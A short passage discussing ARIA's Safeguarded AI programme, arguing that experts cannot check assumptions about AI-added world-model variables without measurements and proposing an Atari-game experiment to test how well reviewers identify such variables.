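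Zou's 2026 criticism concerns an earlier stage, because nobody can audit the roles of variables in a learned world model that leaves out its assumptions. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to build models that people can audit, relies on experts to check such assumptions. That makes sense for assumptions stated in base variables, which experts can compare with experience. To check an assumption about a variable that an AI system added, experts need measurements as well as equations, and neither a better modelling language nor a faster prover will provide those measurements.

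Supporters of Dalrymple's plan have also complained that nobody built small prototypes early on to show how the parts would fit together. A later ARIA funding call asked for some, with Atari games as an example. Games would suit this question well because their source code lists the hidden variables. Researchers could give an AI system only the screen and the controls, let it add variables to a partial model of the game, and have reviewers say what each variable stands for based on its role. The researchers could then check the reviewers' answers against the code to measure how often a convincing role leads reviewers to the wrong referent.
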